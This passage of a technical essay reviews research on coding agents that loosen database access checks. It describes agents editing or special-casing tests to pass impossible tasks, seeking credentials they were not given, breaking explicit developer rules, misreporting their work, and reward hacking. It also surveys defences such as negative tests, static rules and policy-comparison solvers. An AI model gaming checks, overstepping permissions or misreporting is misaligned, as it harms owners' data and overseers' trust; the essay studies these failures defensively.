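The best-known measurement of test cheating is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It uses programming tasks from LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real projects), with the tests changed so that no correct solution can pass. The "one-off" version alters one expected answer, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent was instructed to follow the written description over the tests and not to modify the tests, so any pass was a cheat.

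OpenAI's GPT-5, then among the strongest models, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that checked for particular test inputs or interfered with how the tests compared values.

The conditions affected these rates a great deal:

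- On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.
- Letting agents submit repeatedly and see which tests failed raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.
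- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways.
- Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and flag the task for a human lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These models are now old, but later ones behave similarly. System cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, include comparable figures. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and Opus 4.6 on impossible coding problems, and the website All Things How gives them for Opus 4.7:

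| Model | Cheating rate, no special prompt | Cheating rate, prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 runs, and small differences may be due to chance. The drop for Opus 4.7 is large enough to take seriously. But without the special prompt, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as its predecessor, and developers who ask for a repair rarely add one.

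OpenAI tested its own models for a different behaviour, which is whether they go beyond the target they have permission to work on when a task is difficult or impossible. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Repairing an access check is one such setting, since the agent normally has permission to edit the policy.

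These numbers are hard to apply to access checks, mainly because the conditions differ. In ImpossibleBench, honest success was impossible and an instruction forbade the obvious shortcut, whereas in the bookkeeper's case a correct repair existed and nobody had stated a rule. Having an honest option should make loosening less common than test cheating, but the missing rule should make it more common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 45% can't serve as even a rough estimate for access checks.

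What does carry over, I would argue with some caution on the reader's behalf, is narrower.

The same model can cheat often or rarely depending on how the prompt is worded, whether it gets repeated failure messages, and whether it has an acceptable way to stop. A developer who pastes in one error after another and says "still broken" roughly recreates the conditions in which these agents cheated more.

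Measuring loosening edits directly also requires choosing a denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines the hacking rate as the share of confirmed cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests, because if all solutions counted, a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of zero. The equivalent for access checks is the share of loosening edits among repairs that made the request succeed.

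### Agents that meet a refusal

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied something closer to a permission error. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as source files that the agent could not read or change. Eight models worked on the tasks with a budget of 80 steps each, for 19,371 runs in total. For each run, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. With a locked file, for example, that might be after the agent had tried to edit the file, been refused, and checked who owned it.

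When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6% of runs without a tool for requesting help found enough evidence to show this, after 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% continued until the budget ran out. In 3.8% of runs, the agent made a request that the researchers classed as unsafe, and each of those runs included at least one such request after the evidence was already sufficient. The share of runs with an unsafe request ranged from zero for two Qwen models to 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 4.1%.

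Nearly all the unsafe requests were attempts to obtain credentials the agent had not been given. Across all obstacle types, 167 runs without the help tool contained an unsafe request, and only 5 of those runs interfered with existing tests, which the task forbade. In ImpossibleBench, agents often broke a similar rule. The models differ, but so do the obstacles, which were impossible tests in ImpossibleBench and locked files here. Agents may mostly target whatever is blocking them. If so, an access check that blocks a request is at more risk than the low rate of test tampering here suggests.

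The 3.8% still doesn't measure how often agents loosen access checks. The closest behavior in these runs is trying to change the locked file's permissions, which Chen and colleagues treat as a normal part of diagnosing the problem. The attempt also fails, because the agent doesn't own the file. The experiment doesn't cover agents that can change the policy blocking them, as the bookkeeper's agent could.

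The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. Among pairs of runs that had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, and runs stopped by the step limit or by repeated replies without a tool call fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests may have fallen partly because the runs were shorter, which left agents less time to do something unsafe. In ten runs, the tool also led an agent to give up on a temporary fault that would have cleared by itself.

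Agents gathered the evidence about as often and as early with the tool as without it, so the tool changed how they used the evidence. That counts against ignorance as the explanation, at least for these tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completed tasks, which is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

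A researcher could take the bookkeeper's project, give an agent the same failing request many times, and change one thing at a time, starting by stating the security invariant. If the prompt says that nobody outside a firm can read the firm's invoices and the agent still adds the allow-all policy, a vague request can't be the reason. If the agent stops adding it, the result is harder to interpret, because a habit can also be sensitive to wording. With Claude Opus 4.5, policy wording that made the intent explicit removed the loophole behaviour, which fits a vague rule. But in ImpossibleBench, the original instruction not to modify the tests was already clear, and stricter wording still changed the cheating rate enormously.

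Another test is to show the finished change to the same model in a new conversation and ask who can now read the table. A model that gives the wrong answer misunderstood the policy. If it correctly answers "everyone", it had the knowledge and didn't apply it during the repair. The researcher should include some correct repairs, because a model that calls every policy unsafe hasn't shown that it understands any of them. The reviewer also needs the same information as the original agent. If it recognises the problem only after seeing a file that the harness left out, the missing file caused the mistake.

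When an agent discloses a risk, it gives evidence of what it noticed and lets the owner refuse the risk. In some runs of Deng and colleagues' replays, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the flawed code anyway, which misunderstanding can't explain. Silence is much weaker evidence. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reran part of ImpossibleBench on newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats unprompted but admitted all of them when asked for a final report. An agent's failure to mention an allow-all policy is therefore poor evidence that it meant to hide the policy, and a developer can learn a lot by asking.

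The most informative test would make the correct repair as easy as the allow-all policy. The researcher could write both policies in advance, confirm that each makes the page load, and let the agent apply either one with a single command. If the agent now chooses the narrow policy, it was probably loosening access before because the narrow repair was hard to find. If it still chooses the allow-all policy, effort doesn't explain the choice, and the researcher can use the review test to check whether the agent understands the difference between the two policies. The Multiview report in Shen and colleagues' experiment did something similar for human administrators.

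## Stating the access rule in instructions and in training

The bookkeeper's developer could have told the agent who may read an invoice. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives agents such a rule and counts how often they still loosen the check. In the closest experiment, Deng and colleagues' replays, fewer function-fix flaws returned when the agent had security guidance, but the drop could be due to chance. There is more evidence on how agents treat written instructions in general, and on what happens when training rewards secure code.

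### Turning "make it secure" into a rule

An instruction such as "make it secure" leaves the agent to guess which requests the owner wants to allow. A usable rule lists who may do what to which rows. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and the developer could put this in it:

```
Invoices
- Members of a firm may read that firm's invoices.
- Only the person who created an invoice may edit or delete it.
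- Nobody else may read or change an invoice, logged in or not.
```

When a request is refused
- Find out which check refused it and who the caller was.
- If your repair only restores access listed above, make it.
- If it would let anyone do something not listed, don't apply it.
  Explain who would gain access to what, and ask.
```

The first line gives the agent the fact it couldn't find in the schema, so it can write the `same_firm` policy without asking. "Logged in or not" rules out the policy that requires only a login, which an agent might otherwise consider strict enough.

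A developer might prefer a shorter rule, such as "never turn off row-level security". An agent can obey that rule and still switch the query to the service-role key or wrap it in a function that skips the policies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, faced a similar choice when they generated security tests. They first stated an effect that must always hold and deliberately left out the possible defences, because naming one would have steered the tests towards it. A rule about effects covers every route to the invoices, including routes the developer has never heard of. But to work out whether an edit breaks the rule, the agent needs to know which PostgreSQL features bypass policies.

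The last instruction has to leave room for correct repairs. A flat ban on widening access would have kept the bookkeeper locked out, since she needed a policy that gave her access to her colleagues' invoices. Giving agents a way to hand over a problem reduced unsafe requests in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But questions also annoy people. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found developers telling agents to stop asking for confirmation in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and DAPLab complains in a post that agents ask shallow questions and miss the important ones. So it makes sense for agents to ask only about repairs that would grant unlisted access, and to specify what the questions contain. Asking "Should I update the policy?" doesn't help a developer who doesn't know SQL, but almost any owner can answer "This would let every customer read all invoices. Do you want that?"

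### Supabase's test of its own guide

In August 2026 Supabase tested whether agents could set up access rules correctly from its guide to row-level security. The guide had 56,974 page views in 90 days, and 31% of readers called it unhelpful. In *Are Supabase docs agent-friendly?*, Limonczenko and Richers (2026) describe the test and the changes they made.

Limonczenko and Richers wrote their prompt as an imagined user with two applications, a to-do list that people could share and a weather dashboard that anyone could view. The prompt asked the agent to read the guide and set up "the database access rules". It didn't mention security or policies, because they wanted to see what an agent would do for someone who couldn't spot a mistake. The link to the guide did contain the words "row-level security", which gave the agent a hint. They graded the results against a checklist drawn from experts,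 internal training and other sources. They didn't base the checklist on the guide, because an agent that followed a flawed guide would then have passed.

In the first runs, the anonymous role could still insert, update, delete and truncate on all six tables, a total of 24 write grants. Visitors to the weather dashboard needed only read access, and the to-do lists were private.

Limonczenko and Richers write that agents "were granting" this access, but the grader listed the privileges as "still granted", and the remedy was to revoke the defaults. So the agents had apparently left Supabase's automatic grants in place. They were setting up new databases, no request had failed, and they removed no check to clear an error. The grants also don't prove that a visitor could change the data. With RLS on and no policy for writing, PostgreSQL would reject a visitor's insert. (Truncating, which empties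 a whole table, is an exception, because row-level security doesn't apply to it.)

The team added steps to the guide, with code to copy, that revoke all the default grants and then add access back deliberately. Their chart shows the check on write grants failing through 16 August and passing every day afterwards. The post is dated 1 August, so either the date is wrong or someone updated the text later.

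The checklist also required tests that verify the access rules, and the agents wrote none. Limonczenko and Richers added advice on writing them, but the agents still failed the check. The pair concluded that an agent doesn't necessarily read a page from start to finish but picks out what looks relevant to its task. When they moved the test examples next to the policy code that a reader would copy, the check passed.

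This is a before-and-after comparison by a vendor, which did not report the number of runs or list the models. The team also revised the guide until its own test passed, so agents might still go wrong on a different project. Still, the daily results after 16 August suggest concrete steps in the right place changed what the agents did.

A developer who pastes in an error message rarely adds a link to the guide. If placement matters this much, the safest place for an access rule may be the code that the agent is about to edit. PostgreSQL can attach a comment to a policy:

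```sql
comment on policy same_firm on invoices is
  'Only members of the firm may read. Ask the owner before widening.';
```

The comment stays with the policy after the conversation that produced it is gone. An agent starting a new session would see the comment if it listed the policies with their comments, and it would be even less likely to miss a comment above an ownership filter in the source code. Whether either comment would stop an agent from loosening the check is untested.

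### A checklist that loads with the agent

Supabase also publishes agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. Rodrigues lists six security points in the main one:

| Point in the checklist | What it does for a repair |
|---|---|
| Don't base access on `user_metadata` | Rules out a loosening edit |
| Keep the service-role key out of browser code | Rules out a loosening edit |
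| Set `security_invoker = true` on views | Rules out a loosening edit |
| An update also needs a read policy | Explains an update that changes zero rows |
| Replacing a stored file needs insert, select and update policies | Explains a failed upload |
| Deleting a user leaves the user's token valid, so end the sessions first | Ends access that should have stopped |

The two explanations may prevent as much damage as the prohibitions. An agent that knows why an update changed zero rows can add the missing read policy and has less reason to try `using (true)`. But the checklist applies to every Supabase project, so it can't include a rule for who may read the invoices. It also has no instructions for when a repair would widen access.

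Supabase first put the security guidance in separate reference files, which agents sometimes skipped. It then moved everything critical into the main file, which is about 100 lines long. In a small six-task test that Rodrigues reports, adding the skill to Supabase's tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 58% to 71% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 63% to 71%. The larger models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gained 17 points each.

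The skill also recommends that agents save time by changing the database schema directly during development and writing a migration only once the schema has settled. This could keep edits that loosen access checks out of the commit history.

Newer models need the skill less. On 31 July, Supabase (2026) released Supabase Evals, a public benchmark that runs agents on real Supabase projects. On tasks that involved building something, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored 100% without a skill. Loading the skills brought two more models up to 100%: Claude Sonnet 5, which had scored 78% without them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 89%. GPT-5.4 mini started at 78% and reached 89%. These scores are consistent with a set of only nine tasks, so each GPT model's gain could come from a single task. Agents also got a second attempt after a failure, so the scores are higher than a developer would get on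 the first try.

The benchmark includes repairing a broken RLS policy, and some of its checks test whether a user can reach certain data. A task that combined the two would closely resemble the bookkeeper's case, but Supabase's announcement doesn't include a separate score for policy repairs.

The model also has to read written guidance for it to help. Another Supabase skill, on good PostgreSQL practice, loaded in only about 10% of the sessions where it was available. After Supabase rewrote the skill's description, that share rose to 60%. Even with skills loaded, Claude Code consulted the documentation in under 40% of the tasks.

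### Instructions that agents read and break

An agent can also read a rule and break it. DAPLab's post describes a researcher who used two popular kinds of file to give standing rules to Cline, a coding tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which disregarded both. She says this is because the files "just add text" and their rules start to conflict as the files grow.

She proposes that an agent first pick out the rules relevant to a task, settle any conflicts between them, and then apply them. But most of her remedies are also text. One places the selected rules at the top of the prompt, which may make the agent more likely to comply but doesn't force it to.

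In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from the Thoughtworks case in which an assistant defended a public storage bucket. Their team now loads a file of security rules into every session. Under these rules, the agent must refuse and explain why if someone asks it to make something public or skip a check. The team pairs the file with automated checks that can block a deployment, rather than relying on the agent to refuse. They publish no comparison of the agents' behaviour before and after introducing the file.

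Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs in which agents had to rebuild a missing feature and the prompt explicitly prohibited looking up the original code. Agents looked it up and used it in 16% of the runs, and in 40% of the worst model's runs, mostly by searching the project's version history. The researchers then removed the history. Copying an answer differs from loosening access to a table, but both are forbidden shortcuts to a passing result.

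Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories provides the largest body of evidence from ordinary work. It found that 38.33% of misalignment cases violated an explicit developer constraint, a figure that is widely applicable but easy to misread.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The 38.33% is a share of these episodes, each of which could have more than one label. It is not the share of rules that agents break, which would require counting the rules they followed as well.

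In some violations, agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to. In another, an agent turned a small SQL change, meant to allow empty values in a column, into a full migration. The more serious violations included unauthorized destructive commands. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the violations to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, though their model's labels for causes matched the human experts' only 72% of the time. This finding fits DAPLab's complaint better than the theory that developers write unclear rules.

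Violations made up 49.49% of episodes in tools that run in a terminal, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and 32.26% in code editors. Between February 2025 and April 2026, their share grew but the total number of episodes per developer message fell, so agents may have improved at other things without breaking more rules.

The study gives no figure for access checks, and its method would miss most edits that loosen them because it counts only what a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. The developer in the bookkeeper case saw a working page and so had no reason to complain.

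Asking the agent to confirm that it kept the rule also has limited value. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. In more than a quarter of those, it also violated a constraint and reported that it had met the developer's condition when it visibly hadn't.

### Training on hidden security tests

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more reliably than it rewards obedience to a developer's constraints, because working code is easier to measure. If so, the reward could include security. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, use this formula:

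r = (1 − λ) · f + λ · s

Here f is the score on functional tests, s is the security score, and λ is the weight on security, which they set to 0.5. Suppose f is 1 if the bookkeeper's page loads and s is 1 if strangers stay out. With the invented odds used earlier, a narrow policy makes the page load 41% of the time. An agent that tries one and leaves the page broken if it fails would expect 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70. Three ways of scoring give these results:

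| Reward | Allow-all policy | Leave the page broken | Try a narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests only | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Half functional, half security | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Credit only if both pass | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

The allow-all policy scores highest when only functional tests count. When the security score s is included, the narrow attempt scores highest if λ is above about 0.37. If both kinds of test must pass, the allow-all policy scores zero. The last two results assume that s drops to 0 when the agent opens the table. If the security tests can't detect that change, the allow-all policy gets the full score again.

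*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) based 60% of the reward on functional tests and 40% on Bandit, which searches Python code for insecure patterns. In the pilot, Bandit flagged no programs from any model, so the security score was always 1 and couldn't separate good code from bad. Bandit would also give the bookkeeper's agent a perfect score, because it doesn't read SQL policies.

A model can also score well on security by writing code that does nothing. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used a trained vulnerability detector as the reward and noted that empty code would always count as safe. To keep the model from exploiting this, they also compared each program's length and structure with what the model wrote before training. This comparison, used in place of a functional test, would offer little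 protection against a loosened check, because changing a policy to `using (true)` barely changes a program's length or structure.

Le and colleagues instead ran attacks against the code. One model wrote scripts that tried to exploit each program, and fixed rules then inspected what happened. They trained two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on separate tasks. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed both the functional and the security tests:

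| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| Learned scorer | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| Executed attacks | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| Executed attacks and static analysis | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| Executed attacks and learned scorer | 51.95 | 77.26 |

With the 3B model, the rewards from static analysis and from the learned scorer kept rising while the results on the separate tests fell, which is reward hacking in the literal sense discussed earlier. The table counts only programs that also worked, so a model couldn't gain by writing safe but useless code. When Le and colleagues used the same attacks to guide repairs by existing agents, without any training, the share of tasks that passed the functional tests rose by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

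Their fixed rules look for general signs of an attack, such as a dangerous command or a leaked marker. They would miss a query that returns Ana's invoice to Ben unless they also checked who sent the request and who owns the row. During training, any outcome that the rules couldn't classify counted as secure, so an allow-all policy would probably receive the full security score.

Wang and colleagues built their training tasks from real vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. They removed a feature from each project and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and was secure. The 679 tasks cover 177 categories of weakness in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

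The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to imitate 594 of a DeepSeek model's solutions that had passed both kinds of test. They used supervised training and left reinforcement learning for later. For 108 of the solutions, the DeepSeek model had received a hint about the vulnerability. The researchers deleted the hints before training, so the small model learned to produce secure code from requests that didn't ask for it.

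Training improved function as well as security:

| Test set | Functional tests passed, before and after | Functional and security tests passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Python (186 tasks) | 12.90% → 27.96% | 2.10% → 5.91% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript (82 tasks) | 12.19% → 36.59% | 0% → 8.54% |

On the Python tasks, much of the security gain came from more solutions working. The share of working solutions that were also secure rose only from about 16% to 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, produced working solutions for 84.40% of these tasks, and about a quarter of those solutions were secure.

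In the paper's comparison of tests, the project developers' own security tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, usually because they required a detail of the original fix. The generated tests, which checked whether an attack succeeded, rejected 2.8%. An access-check test would also reject a secure solution if it required an error when Ben requests Ana's invoice, since row-level security correctly returns an empty list.

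Wang and colleagues list authorization boundaries among the requirements a prompt may leave out, so their work covers more than standard flaws such as injection. But they report the training gains for all kinds of weakness together, and the gain for authorization may differ. Their tasks also ask an agent to write a missing feature, whereas the bookkeeper's agent already had a working check and a reason to weaken it.

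A training task closer to her case would start with a check that wrongly refuses one user. Hidden tests would confirm that that user gets in and everyone else stays out. The task would also need to state whether colleagues may read each other's invoices, or reward the agent for asking. Otherwise it would teach the model to assume that one firm's sharing rule applies at another.

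## Tests, policy comparison and permissions that stop a loosened check

An owner who can't retrain the model can still put something between the agent's edit and the live application. The options differ in what they examine:

| Defence | What it examines | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test | The response to a real request | A particular caller can't get a particular row | Callers, rows and routes that nobody tested |
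| Static rule | The text of SQL files | The text contains a known risky pattern | What the owner wants to be public |
| Policy comparison | The old and new policies | Whether any request is newly allowed | Access that bypasses those policies |
| Restricted credentials and approval | Who is making the change | An agent can't apply it alone | A bad change that a person approves |

### Negative tests need a second user

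The owner of Ana and Ben's application forbids 8 of the 12 caller-invoice pairs: the visitor with any of the four invoices, Ben with Ana's three, and Ana with Ben's one. A developer who logs out and requests the whole table tests only the visitor's four pairs. This test catches an allow-all policy that covers every role, but misses the policy that admits any logged-in user. A visitor still gets nothing under that second policy, so catching it requires a second account.

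Testing only with logged-in users can miss data that is open to visitors. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. When Palmer retested it in May 2025, the database appeared to restrict requests from logged-in users. He then removed the authorization header, which made the database treat him as a visitor, and found that he could read the table freely. He could also skip the payment step by inserting a record marked as paid. A test suite with two logged-in users and no visitor would have passed.

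Palmer had also run a larger anonymous probe in March of that year. His script opened the home pages of 1,645 Lovable projects and altered each page's data requests to ask for everything. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 projects (10.3%). The script never logged in, so it couldn't find tables open to anyone with an account.

A database test can play all three callers by setting the role and the login token before each query. This one uses pgTAP, a testing add-on for PostgreSQL:

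```sql
begin;
select plan(3);
-- As postgres: insert three invoices for Ana and one for Ben

set local role authenticated;
set local request.jwt.claims = '{"sub": "<Ana''s user ID>"}';
select is(count(*), 3::bigint, 'Ana gets her three') from invoices;

set local request.jwt.claims = '{"sub": "<Ben''s user ID>"}';
select is(count(*), 1::bigint, 'Ben gets his one') from invoices;

set local role anon;
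set local request.jwt.claims = '{"role": "anon"}';
select is(count(*), 0::bigint, 'A visitor gets none') from invoices;

select * from finish();
rollback;
```

Each query requests the whole table, so three queries cover all 12 pairs for reading. The test creates its own rows and removes them at the end, which means it also works in a development database that has only one real user. (If the anonymous role has no read grant, as on newer Supabase projects, the last query raises an error instead of returning zero, and the test has to expect that error.)

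The counts under different edits show where the test is blind:

| Edit | Ana (should be 3) | Ben (should be 1) | Visitor (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off, or an allow-all policy for every role | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Any logged-in user | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Allow-all policy for the anonymous role only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Firm ID read from `user_metadata` | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| New security definer function that returns the table | 3 | 1 | 0 |

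The last two edits pass the test. It can catch the `user_metadata` edit only if it gives Ben a token in which he claims to belong to Ana's firm, as an attacker would. It can catch the function only if it calls every function and view that the web API exposes. The test also doesn't run the server's own code, so it would miss a deleted ownership filter or a route that uses the service-role key. To check for those, a developer can log in as Ben and request the URL of Ana's invoice. Inserts, updates and deletes need separate tests.

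### Who may change the tests

These tests offer no protection if the agent can edit them. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that agents make a test run pass by deleting failing tests, weakening assertions or rewriting tests to expect the faulty behaviour. Here an agent would only have to change Ben's expected count from 1 to 4.

OWASP recommends writing authorization tests by hand and using an automated check to flag any pull request in which an agent deletes tests or reduces the number of assertions. That check wouldn't flag an agent that changed a test's expected value from 1 to 4, so a safer rule is to require a person's approval for any change to the access tests.

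Some of those changes will be right. If the owner decides that Ben may see Ana's invoices after all, the correct expected count is 4, but the agent still has to wait for someone to agree to the change. An owner can make that decision without knowing SQL, because the question is whether Ben should see one invoice or four.

Locking the tests stops an agent from editing them, but ImpossibleBench found that agents with read-only tests still cheated in other ways. For example, an agent could write a policy that makes an exception for two user IDs it found in the test file. Generating new IDs on every run makes that harder.

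### Static rules

A static rule searches code without running it. It needs no test users and takes seconds, so a team can run it on every change. React Doctor's *supabase-rls-policy-risk* documents a rule of this kind for projects built with React, a popular library for web pages. The rule searches SQL files for these patterns:

- a statement that disables RLS on a table
- a policy with the condition `auth.role() = 'service_role'`
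- a policy for inserts, updates, deletes or all commands with the condition `true`
- a policy that names no command and has the condition `true`

The line the bookkeeper's agent wrote matches the last pattern. The `service_role` pattern is probably less dangerous than React Doctor's documentation suggests. The documentation describes such a policy as a bypass exposed to client roles, but the policy's condition is false for ordinary callers, so it normally gives them no access.

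The rule deliberately passes a policy that says `for select` and has the condition `true`. Vir's example, the policy on a table of users, has exactly this form, and so does `allow_read` on Ana and Ben's invoices. The reason for the exception becomes clear from two policies side by side:

```sql
create policy public_read on weather for select using (true);
create policy public_read on users   for select using (true);
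```

The weather table is supposed to be public and the users table is not, but the statements differ only in the table's name. A rule that flagged both would raise a false alarm for every public table, and developers would learn to ignore it. A rule could guess from names such as `users` or columns such as `email`, though a club may want its list of members to be public. What's missing is the owner's intention, and the owner can supply it by keeping a list of public tables in the project. The rule could then flag an always-true read policy on any table that isn't on the list. (The agent must not be free to add tables to the list, for the same reason that it must not edit the tests.)

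An agent can also satisfy a rule about text by accident. React Doctor's published prompt for agents fixing flagged policies asks for ownership or membership checks and forbids disabling the rule. But an agent that only replaced `true` with `auth.uid() is not null` would also clear the warning, and Ben could still read all four invoices. The rule also can't flag policies that an agent applies through a live database connection, because they never appear in the SQL files.

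The documentation says that a match proves only that a pattern occurred in the source, not what the product's owner intended. It also tells readers to ignore a match if a later statement in the migration tightens the policy again.

Lovable's 2025 scanner seems to have used a cruder test. The company released it on 24 April, a month after Palmer had reported the exposed projects. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any row-level security policy, not whether the policy was correct, so an allow-all policy would pass. A developer who gave an agent the warning "no policy found" would in effect be asking for the shortest policy that clears it, which is `using (true)`.

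Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and his account describes the scanner as it was in 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records that Lovable disputes the vulnerability on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Still, Linkable failed Palmer's retest a month after the scanner came out.

### Asking whether a policy permits anything new

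A test tries particular callers and rows, while a solver can reason about all of them at once. The kind used here, an SMT solver, takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Write Old(u, r) for "caller u may read row r under the old policy" and New(u, r) for the same statement about the new policy. The solver gets this formula:

New(u, r) and not Old(u, r)

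Suppose an agent has replaced Ana and Ben's ownership policy with one that only requires a login. The formula becomes

(u is logged in) and not (u is logged in and u owns r)

which is true whenever u is logged in and somebody else owns r. The solver returns one such case, say Ben and one of Ana's invoices. It invents the caller and the row, so it would find the problem even in an empty database. If the new policy were the same as the old one or stricter, the solver would prove that no such case exists.

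AWS sells this comparison for cloud permissions, charging for each use. It announced the feature in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). The example in AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* resembles the deleted ownership filter. The existing policy lets users start and stop a server only if the server's owner tag matches their user name. The new policy omits that condition, so the check returns "FAIL". A team can run the check on every pull request and have the result posted as a comment. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* also describes checks for particular forbidden actions and for public access to a resource.

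Amazon has a similar tool for Cedar, its open-source language for permissions inside an application. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the tool compares a new set of policies with the old set and classifies it as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Two sets are incomparable if each allows something the other denies. In the article's example, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three simpler ones that look equivalent. The tool classifies them as less permissive because the new rule against viewing private photos also applies to the photos' owners.

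Cedar's developers have proved mathematically that their translation from policies to formulas is correct. So when the tool reports no new access, no possible request gains access, which a test suite can't guarantee. When it reports a difference, at least one real request gets a different decision.

But the bookkeeper's correct repair also permits something new. Assume that whoever creates an invoice belongs to its firm, and compare each possible policy first with the old one and then with the rule that the owner wants:

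| New policy | Compared with "creators only" | Compared with "members of the firm only" |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Equivalent | Less permissive |
| `same_firm` | More permissive | Equivalent |
| Any logged-in user | More permissive | More permissive |
| Allow-all | More permissive | More permissive |

Comparing a repaired policy with the owner's rule separates the good repair from the harmful ones, whereas comparing it with the old policy gives the same result for all of them. AWS supports comparison with the owner's rule through a reference policy, which sets the most that any developer's policy may allow. This maximum also stays the same over many repairs. If each new policy is instead compared with the previous one, every approved widening becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

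The solver also catches the edit that replaced `app_metadata` with `user_metadata`, even though that edit didn't change any count in the database test. Unless the solver is given the assumption that the two values always match, it will find a caller whose `user_metadata` contains a firm that is missing from their `app_metadata`.

### Policies that live in a database

IAM and Cedar policies are written in languages designed for permissions. For database policies, a better model is Scooter, a language for describing tables, policies and changes to them, and Sidecar, the program that checks the changes. *Scooter & Sidecar* (Renner, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social network that wants to let moderators edit users' profile texts. Ordinary users have level 0, moderators 1 and administrators 2. The developer writes `adminLevel >= 0` instead of `adminLevel > 0`, which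 would let every user edit everyone's text. Sidecar stops the migration and prints an example of a user who "CAN NOW ACCESS" somebody else's record.

The corrected policy also permits more than the old one, since moderators gain a right. Scooter has a separate command for loosening a policy, whose name begins with `Weaken`, and the developer's example includes a reason. Sidecar doesn't check the strictness of changes made this way, so the developer could repeat the `>=` mistake there. But a reviewer can search for `Weaken` to find the changes that deliberately loosen a policy.

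People have made such mistakes in repairs. Renner and colleagues cite the blogging platform Ghost, where a patch for a bug in the access rules accidentally let contributors edit posts. A reorganisation of the rules in HotCRP, a program for reviewing conference papers, gave administrator rights to people who hadn't logged in. Sidecar produced a counterexample for the HotCRP change and checked most safe migrations in under a second.

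None of these tools reads PostgreSQL's policies. A comparable check for the invoices table would have to work out each role's total access before and after a migration, because the harmful change may not be in a policy. It would need to include:

- the grants, the RLS switch, and the way permissive and restrictive policies combine
- views and functions that run with their creator's rights
- the tables that a policy's condition looks things up in, and the policies on those tables
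- SQL's treatment of null, which makes some comparisons neither true nor false

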